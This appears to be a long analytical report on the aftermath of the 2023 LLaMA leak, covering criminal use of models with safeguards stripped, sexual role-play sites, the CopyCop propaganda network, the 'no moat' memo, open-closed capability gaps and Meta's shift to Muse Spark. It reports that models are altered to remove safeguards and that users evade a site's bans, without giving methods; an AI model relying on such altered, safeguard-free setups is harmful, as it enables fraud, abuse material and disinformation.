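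The supply of such models does not show which ones criminals use, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that run on or recommend them, and found 1,643. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The other 1,232 had both legitimate and harmful uses. In the 2025 study, Lin and colleagues had checked 229 such applications by hand and judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The two teams used different definitions and search methods, so the higher figure does not show that the malicious share quadrupled.

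Few people seem to use most of these applications. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, or an average of seven each. Lin and colleagues also found little sign of interest on underground forums, where only 32 of 16,106 listings concerned models without safeguards. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services like WormGPT. This advice matters despite being rare, because a criminal who follows it no longer needs to buy anything on a forum, and researchers can't see what happens next.

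### Sexual role-play

The clearest misuse of the leaked LLaMA was to build sexual chatbots. Futurism recounts a June 2023 *Washington Post* report on the practice, which gave the example of "Allie", a chatbot that presents itself as an 18-year-old woman. Allie's role-play allegedly included rape and abuse, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*. Llama 2 came out in July, so Allie's model must have come from the first generation.

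Whether Allie counts as a harm is debatable. Sexual fiction for adults was not on the senators' list, and even violent fiction has no direct victim. Sexual scenarios about children are much closer to what the senators warned about, and Fortune found that the most popular scenarios on Chub, a role-play website, involved such text. Chub's founder told Fortune that an earlier closed service, Character.AI, had revealed the demand and that the open release of Llama then set off something like a gold rush. This is rare evidence about cause because it comes from someone in the business. But the founder's phrase "Llama being released open-source" could refer to the leak, Llama 2 or both.

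By 2025 the business had grown and moved to later models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used open models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered hacking or malicious code. The sites most often used a derivative of Llama 2. One site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Others had reported that it hosted role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. Muah.AI banned such prompts and began removing them, but users found ways around the rules.

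Muah.AI's two basic models were altered versions of a Mistral model and of Llama 3, which it had renamed, apparently to hide where they came from. The researchers identified them from users' discussions on Muah.AI's chat server. Subscribers who paid more could also use GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Such mixing is common, and 71% of the 52 websites also offered closed models or ones with their safeguards intact. Operators seem to choose closed models for their quality and use open ones to handle requests that closed models refuse.

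The evidence of harm from open weights is stronger for sexual images than for text. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This supports what the senators said about open models in general, but LLaMA produces only text, so it did not generate these images.

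There is much less evidence on the other two harms the senators warned about, privacy violations and harassment. In the 2025 study, models without safeguards answered 76% of requests about violating someone's privacy, compared with 32% for ordinary models, and 238 of the 11,598 models were advertised as producing hateful or insulting speech. Neither finding shows that anyone used a Llama model to stalk or harass a real person.

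### CopyCop

CopyCop, a covert Russian network, is responsible for the best-documented political misuse of a Llama model. It publishes fake news websites to weaken support for Ukraine and divide the countries that back it. The security company Recorded Future reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (September 2025) that the network had set up more than 300 websites since the start of the year. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's federal election and at least 141 posed as French news outlets. Others imitated American local newspapers, a separatist movement in the Canadian province of Alberta, and a fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

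Recorded Future attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The network registers its web addresses in batches on linked servers, one of which is in Russia and almost certainly also hosts Dougan's personal projects. Researchers at Microsoft, Clemson University and the French government's counter-disinformation agency broadly support the company's account. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have also reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the servers where Dougan runs language models.

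The evidence that CopyCop uses AI to write articles is very strong. Its staff forgot to delete some of the model's remarks, including one about "a clear and concise summary of the original text" at the end of a supposed exclusive. There is almost equally strong evidence that it runs a model on its own servers. A French television interview with Dougan showed a program for running models locally, and Recorded Future found a login page for such a system on servers tied to him.

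There is also good reason to think the model is a Llama. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia, talked about retraining them on Russian state media, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.

Recorded Future's identification of the exact model is much less certain. One leftover remark gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. The company considered this close enough to the March 2023 cutoff of a small Llama 3 model, because the cutoffs that models report are often slightly off. It then chose the two most popular versions without safeguards: dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, which Muah.AI also used, and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. Popularity is weak evidence of what one particular person installed. Recorded Future writes in the report's summary that CopyCop is "likely" using these versions, but later writes only that it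 is "potentially" using one of them. The report is also inconsistent about whether the base model is Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. None of this affects the broader conclusion, since Meta deliberately released both more than a year after the leak.

Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach levels three and four on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence campaign spreads. At level three, a story has spread across several social media platforms, and at level four, mainstream media pick it up. Some CopyCop stories have reached level five, where celebrities or politicians repeat them.

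Llama probably contributed little to this reach. The stories that spread were mainly faked videos, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers, which sympathetic influencers then promoted. CopyCop used the language model mainly to rewrite ordinary news so that its websites looked like real newspapers. Many of those sites were hardly used. Of the 35 aimed at American readers, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. Recorded Future also thinks that altered local models limit the network, because they follow instructions less reliably and leave more of the embarrassing remarks that expose it.

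But no company could cut off Dougan's access to the model, because he ran it on a server that the GRU paid for. By contrast, a company that runs a closed service can close a propagandist's account, as OpenAI did with hundreds of people who misused GPT-3.

In another state-linked case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. This shows military interest in Meta's work, but not the kind of fraud or propaganda that critics forecast in 2023.

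### The leaked model and its successors

The senators wrote about LLaMA, but much of their argument applied to open models generally. The answer therefore depends on whether one counts the fraud and malware linked to LLaMA alone or to all open models.

| Harm | Leaked LLaMA of 2023 | Later Llama models | Verdict on the warnings about LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | No confirmed case | No confirmed case | Undecided |
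| Fraud and malware | Probably two public chatbots for cybercrime | FreedomGPT, on Llama 2 | Correct that criminals would try it; no sign of large scale |
| Privacy violations and harassment | No confirmed case | No confirmed case | Undecided |
| Sexual material involving children | Possibly on Chub | Reported on Muah.AI, which used Llama 3 | Correct for later models, unclear for the leaked one |
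| Propaganda (a warning from the press and researchers) | No confirmed case | CopyCop, probably on Llama 3 | Correct for later models |

Most of the serious entries come from models that Meta chose to publish. The senators themselves pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. This suggests that the leak didn't push Meta towards open release, and so isn't indirectly to blame for those entries. Meta published Llama 2 six weeks after receiving the senators' letter.

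It is also uncertain how much misuse Meta could have prevented by keeping all its models closed. According to 10a Labs, Chinese models' share of new models without safeguards rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these Chinese models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which by 10a Labs' figures now accounts for roughly 30% of the whole collection, about the same as Llama. 10a Labs thinks people switched because Qwen was widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models. If so, someone who wanted a model without safeguards in 2025 would have found one without Meta's help. There were fewer alternatives in 2023, so Meta's decisions probably mattered more then, particularly to the sexual role-play business that was just starting.

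## Did cheap open models erase the lead of closed ones, as the "no moat" memo said?

After LLaMA leaked, Google engineer Luke Sernau worried that hobbyists would use it to make the company's own models unsellable. He argued in an internal memo that free models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI. By December 2026 they had not. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, and Anthropic alone was earning money at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. But open models have stayed within months of the frontier, and on at least one large marketplace they now handle most of the traffic.

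### Sernau's argument

Fortune (2023) reported that the memo circulated inside Google in April 2023. Its title was "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"; "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's word for an advantage that protects a business from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, after somebody shared it on a public chat server. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also disagreed with the memo in an interview with The Verge that TechYes carries.

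Sernau made several claims that need separate scores:

- Google's models had only "a slight edge" in quality, and the best open ones were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".
- People who improved small models cheaply and often would outpace companies that kept retraining giant ones.
- Customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was comparable.
- Google should therefore publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open-source community, as it had done with Chrome and Android.

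Sernau also predicted that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the prediction can't be scored on timing, although the memo's tone was urgent and it described open developers as already "lapping" Google.

### The $300 chatbots

The memo's evidence came from the six weeks after the LLaMA leak. The leaked model could continue a text, but Meta hadn't trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Outsiders added those abilities quickly and cheaply.

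| Model | Release in 2023 | Training cost given in the memo | How its makers judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 March | No figure of its own; similar projects spent a few hundred dollars | The memo mentions no test |
| Vicuna | 19 March | $300 | GPT-4 compared its answers with other chatbots' |
| GPT4All | 25 March | $100 | The memo mentions no test |
| Koala | 3 April | $100 | People compared it with ChatGPT; more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference |
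| Open Assistant | 15 April | No figure | People compared it with ChatGPT and preferred it 48.3% of the time |

A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, kept the costs down. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

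W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, only their 65,536 numbers need training, which is 256 times fewer. Sernau said such an update cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. People can also stack the updates, so one contributor can add dialogue and another can add tool use. Retraining a giant model from scratch discards these improvements, so Sernau expected small models to win in the long run.

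The quality tests were much weaker than the cost figures. Sernau admitted that Vicuna's was "suspect", since it relied on another language model's opinion. Koala could match its description in the table and still lose to ChatGPT, for example if 45% of users preferred ChatGPT, 30% preferred Koala and 25% had no preference. The cost figures also covered only the last step of training. They left out what Meta had spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI had spent on ChatGPT. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website.

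*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), published the same month the memo leaked, tested the approach by fine-tuning open models of several sizes on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble telling the imitations from the original, but standard benchmarks showed clear differences. Imitation had improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving.

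This makes sense because nearly every ChatGPT answer in the training data shows what a confident, well-organised reply looks like, so a model can learn the manner from relatively few examples. Each answer contains only a few facts, though, so the model has to rely on its earlier training for questions about anything else. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by training a powerful base model, the expensive first stage that Sernau wanted Google to do less often. But they also found that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily copy the other's manner.

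So Sernau's first claim was wrong when the memo appeared. SemiAnalysis later compared models on four tests, setting the best model's score in each period to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 75.7 and Llama 2 70B scored 39.9, even though Llama 2 70B came out after the memo and was several times larger than the 13-billion-parameter models Sernau had praised. Open models did not close this gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

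### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open one. Epoch AI has published several such estimates, beginning with one that TIME reported in November 2024. The later ones use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI) estimate the lead only in cybersecurity.

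| Source | Period | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in TIME | November 2024 | Several benchmarks | About a year |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, average | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
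| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Much of the variation in this table comes from differences in the methods, so it doesn't show that the gap fell from a year to three months, doubled and then halved.

How far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models depends on which one it is compared with. According to TIME, it matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released that model in March 2023. Raschka puts Llama only 71 days behind at its release, counting from when a closed model first reached the same score. That gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Both figures can be right, because Llama surpassed the first GPT-4 and came closer to GPT-4o.

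The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks when a better open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous test of whether an open model has caught up. For each day in its 2026 study, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated both models' scores. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treated it as plausibly having caught up. An open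 model could therefore qualify while scoring lower in 95% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap grew from four months to six.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. And closed developers don't always release their best models, as Raschka also cautions. A small practical test, reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, also suggests that the estimate may be too low. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting research reports. No model was good enough to replace its staff, but the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, and the open ones struggled even with those.

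Open models may lag further behind in cybersecurity than they do in general, although the evidence is thinner. The best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, while the October leaders were at 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI found that the cyber gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed, so open models don't seem to be falling further behind.

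A lag in months doesn't tell a customer how much worse the open model is. Mozilla offers one way to convert it, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the closed leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

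2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the open model can manage a seven-hour task, the closed one can manage a task of about twelve hours. The difference matters to a company that wants software to work unattended all day, but a buyer with a ten-minute job may as well choose on price.

Some people expected the gap to vanish. The method in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis data, puts the gap's peak near ten months in December 2024, followed by a fall to between two and three and a half months. In mid-2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a similar trend to zero. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Together, the estimates fit a lag of roughly three to seven months that has persisted through 2025 and 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says open models are in "a state of perpetual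 catch-up". Sernau was right that the leaders would have competitors close behind them, but open models have not overtaken closed ones.

### Did customers stop paying?

The memo's commercial claim held up less well than its technical one, at least judged by revenue. Anthropic sells access to closed models. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, the firm that had published the memo, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $65 billion.

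OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models and switch between them easily, so it should be a favourable place to test Sernau's claim. In a November 2025 paper, Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology found that closed models processed nearly 80% of the service's tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), according to MIT Sloan. This was even though open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run. Sernau had expected customers to leave closed models under roughly these conditions, but most of them kept using those models.

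By mid-2026 many of these developers had left closed models. An investor's blog post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens and closed ones at 30.9%. The post and the earlier study may classify models slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Among these developers, Sernau's prediction looks about three years early.

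A majority of tokens isn't necessarily a majority of spending. If an open model's token costs a fraction p of a closed model's, then:

closed share of spending = 30.9 / (30.9 + 69.1p)

With Nagle and Yue's discount, open models cost 13% as much as closed ones (p = 0.13), and closed models still take about 77% of the money. But the best open models have become more expensive. In September 2026, the top one cost 60% as much as the closed leader, according to Mozilla's comparison. If every open model were priced like that, the closed share would be about 43%. The true share is probably between 43% and 77%, because many users choose open models that are cheaper than the top one.

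OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies with direct contracts, employees with chatbot subscriptions, and people who run open models on their own computers.

Lambert thinks people still pay for closed models because those models keep becoming able to do more valuable work. Once an open model can do the same task, the price of that task collapses, but by then the closed developers are selling something else. In a later Interconnects article, Lambert expects the companies that use and host open models to capture more value in total than the closed developers, spread across many more firms. Sernau could fairly reply that the memo only said customers would refuse to pay if free models were comparable,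 and that free models never were comparable at the top of the market. That reply would defend the memo's commercial claim but concede that its technical claim was wrong.

Google's approach matches the memo's advice for small models but not for large ones, though the memo may not have influenced it. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, including a 31-billion-parameter model released in April 2026, but keeps its flagship Gemini models closed. OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2025, when it released the open gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, the closed GPT-5. The open model scored 141 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150, according to Epoch AI. Neither company lost its place near the top by keeping its best models closed. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three ECI points behind the leaders.

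Nobody can observe how Google would have fared if Gemini had been open. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. A company that publishes its models must therefore be counting on later gains. Sernau based his case for openness on one such gain, the power of owning the platform everyone else builds on, and named Meta as the likely winner.

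### Distillation

Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, was part of Sernau's evidence and has become more important since 2023. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and the memo described how open developers were building small, high-quality datasets from the best answers of existing models. Large companies now distil models this way with billions of words.

DeepSeek demonstrated the method openly in January 2025 by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. The 7-billion version scored 55.5% and the 1.5-billion version 28.9%, so there are limits to how far a developer can shrink a model this way. These gains go well beyond style, but they are consistent with the advice of Gudibande and colleagues,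 who had urged open developers to find better base models. Qwen2.5 was a much stronger base than LLaMA, and R1 writes out its reasoning step by step, so the smaller models could copy its method as well as its tone.

The dispute over whether distillation explains the small gap between Chinese open models and American closed ones is political as well as technical. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *The AI Loophole* puts the scale at more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In November Reuters cited one US official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese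 developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The number of accounts indicates how hard someone tried to copy Claude, not how much their models improved. Epoch AI tried to estimate the benefit, noting that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) combined. The evidence on savings is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation does not need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

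That estimate fits "one factor among several" better than "the main reason", though it is too rough to settle the matter. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a competing explanation from people in the industry, that Chinese companies keep up because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others only have to improve it. This is much closer to the economy Sernau described, in which one organisation pays for the base and everybody else adapts it.

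Distillation may become less useful because closed developers increasingly train their models by trial and error on simulated tasks, such as fixing a large program. The tasks are the valuable part, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, and a rival who buys access to the finished model sees only its answers. Distillation also requires a model to copy. If the accusations are accurate, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* puts it. A developer can use distillation to narrow a rival's lead, but would need another method to overtake the rival.

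### Were the models that caught up cheap?

The leading open models were cheap compared with their closed rivals, but they cost far more to train than the few hundred dollars Sernau had in mind for hobbyists. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of early 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about eleven times higher. But Kimi K2.5 still took about seven times as much computing as Llama 2 70B. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even DeepSeek's low and disputed figures for R1 come to millions of dollars once they include the base model.

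The leading open models are also large. Sernau contrasted models of 13 billion parameters with Google's 540-billion-parameter model and advised the company to treat small versions as more than an afterthought. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. The open-model developers who got closest to the frontier did it by training very large models from scratch, which Sernau had called "the hard path".

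Small models have nevertheless improved greatly. On a test of grade-school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Llama from July 2023 scored about 15%, and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026 scored 93%, according to RedMonk (2026). The test is now too easy to show how small models compare with the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

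## Did Llama become the Linux of AI?

Llama did not become the Linux of AI. In July 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg predicted that open AI models would follow the path of Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial rivals on most servers, and that Llama would lead the way. By September 2025 Llama was no longer the most downloaded family of open models, and in April 2026 Meta launched its successor, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Many developers turned to open models, but mainly to Chinese ones. None of those has the shared ownership that made Linux durable.

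### Zuckerberg's five claims

Zuckerberg made the prediction in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Five of its claims are specific enough to test:

- Open models would develop as Linux had. Developers first chose Linux because it was cheap and they could modify it. Later it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions of Unix, the older system it competed with.
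- The release of Llama 3.1 would be a turning point, after which most developers would mainly use open models.
- Starting in 2025, Llama models would become "the most advanced in the industry".
- Giving Llama away would not cost Meta a large advantage, because competitors would soon match any model and because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.
- Closing American models would not keep them from China, and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

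Zuckerberg also explained what Meta stood to gain. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Llama therefore needed many outside tools and specialised chips, which would appear only if other companies used it too.

The claims were plausible at the time, since Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals, as Fortune (2024) noted.

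### What Linux had and Llama lacked

Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, published the first version of Linux in 1991. A year later he adopted the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose. People who distribute a changed version must publish their changes on the same terms. Nobody can withdraw these rights from a user who follows the license.

Thousands of programmers have since written parts of Linux, many of them for competing companies such as Intel and Google. Contributors or their employers generally keep the copyright in their own code, so no company could make later versions private without the others' consent. Torvalds still makes the final decisions about the official version, but if he started making bad ones, other people could copy the code and continue developing it without him.

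Llama's licence was much more restrictive than Linux's. It required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission and all users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms. Linux users can also lose their rights by breaking the terms of its licence, but those terms don't restrict what they use the software for. Developers using Llama also had to display "Built with Llama" on their products, a rule that almost nobody follows, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

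The licence probably mattered less than the way people improve a model. When a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, the fix can go into the next version for everyone to use, but a fine-tuned Llama is a separate model. Meta trained Llama 4 from scratch, so the thousands of variants that outsiders had made of earlier versions did not improve it.

Outsiders built the tools Zuckerberg wanted, and the tools improved with each contribution, but they didn't tie anyone to Llama. In 2023, for example, volunteers wrote the program llama.cpp to run Llama on home computers. People now use it to run rival models as well, which makes it easy for developers to leave Llama. Switching models is also easier than switching operating systems. Software written for one operating system may need substantial changes to run on another, whereas most language models take in text and return text, so a developer can often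 replace one by changing a setting and rerunning some tests.

Llama differed most from Linux in having a single owner. Meta paid for the training runs and decided each time whether to publish the result.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta denied training on test answers. But the score it advertised at launch from LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, came from an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. Llama got a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 therefore proved wrong in its first year, and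 Meta has not since released a Llama that could change that.

In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. A month later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) contrasts this with the confidence of his 2024 letter. In 2026 Meta closed its best models and then opened some again.

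| Date | Release | Who could download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Anyone, under Meta's licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone, under Meta's licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nobody outside Meta; developers could pay for access |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a laptop | Anyone, under a permissive licence |
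| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Nobody at launch; Meta had not decided whether to publish |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Anyone, under a licence with commercial limits |

At launch, the first Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products and to a few partners in a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more restricted than the closed models of Meta's rivals, which any developer can pay to use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

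In August, Zuckerberg argued for open models again in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about spreading advanced AI widely so that no company or government can dominate it. The essay committed Meta only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". This was narrower than the 2024 letter, which had described open release, generation after generation, as the way for Llama to become the industry standard.

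Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that on the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, "in the next few weeks". The weights took more than nine weeks to appear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is dated 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 under a new name. By then Meta had stronger models. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Meta was still undecided in early September about opening version 1.3. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that the company intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

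The new licence is also stricter than Llama's for most large companies. Lambert reports that Meta now requires a separate agreement from any company that puts the model in its products and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. The Llama 3.1 rule applied to only a handful of technology giants, whereas this one applies to thousands of ordinary large businesses. Those businesses may still use the model internally without a separate agreement.

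Meta's licence is also hard to reconcile with the essay, where Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The licence attaches its conditions to the model's outputs, and Lambert warns that this leaves developers unsure whether they can safely use those outputs to train other models.

### Did openness cost Meta its advantage?

Meta lost the position it held in July 2024, but there is little sign that giving Llama away was the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had models about as good as Llama 3.1, so they had little to gain from copying it. Chinese developers had more to gain, and some built on Llama, but Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 came from their developers' own large training runs. Llama 4's poor reception is a simpler explanation. This evidence doesn't contradict Zuckerberg's claim about Meta's advantage, though nobody can observe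 how a closed Llama would have done.

However, both reasons behind the claim have weakened. Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could give models away because it did not sell access to them. Since July 2026 it has sold access through a paid tier for developers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*). In the letter, Zuckerberg had also played down the value of a short lead. In the 2026 essay he still expected rivals to copy innovations within months, but called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable".

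Meta's recent behaviour matches the second view. In 2024 it published its best model straight away, but in 2026 it kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for at least two months and published it after unveiling a better model. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the return to openness may be an attempt to regain momentum after recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it gives Meta a political argument for government support. Meta could act on either motive without publishing its best work.

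### The Chinese models that took Llama's place

The Chinese model families Qwen (Alibaba), DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot) and GLM (Z.ai) now fill most of the role Zuckerberg had claimed for Llama. Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to an analysis by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence that The Decoder summarises. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. Another analysis, which counted downloads during a model's first year, gave China 44.2% and the United States 27.9% for 2025, The Decoder reports. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable because the analyses count downloads differently. The American share had been above 60% at the end of 2022.

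Derivatives, the altered versions of models that other people publish, show the same change. The Stanford researchers found that about 63% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, the most of any model family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

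These figures measure interest better than use. One automated system can download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once may serve millions of customers. Derivatives are also cheap to make, and Qwen comes in many small sizes that suit hobbyists. According to longform.social, the figure that roughly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models comes from one partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It is an estimate, not a survey result.

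Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Cheaper, open and intelligent* that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, moved many daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch in July 2026. They also reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Composer 2, a model from the popular American coding tool Cursor, is built on Kimi, according to Slashdot. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), in an account of a *Financial Times* report, wrote that the food delivery company DoorDash gives easier work to Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for the hardest. In the same account, the founder of the start-up Lindy said that moving from Anthropic to DeepSeek had saved millions of dollars.

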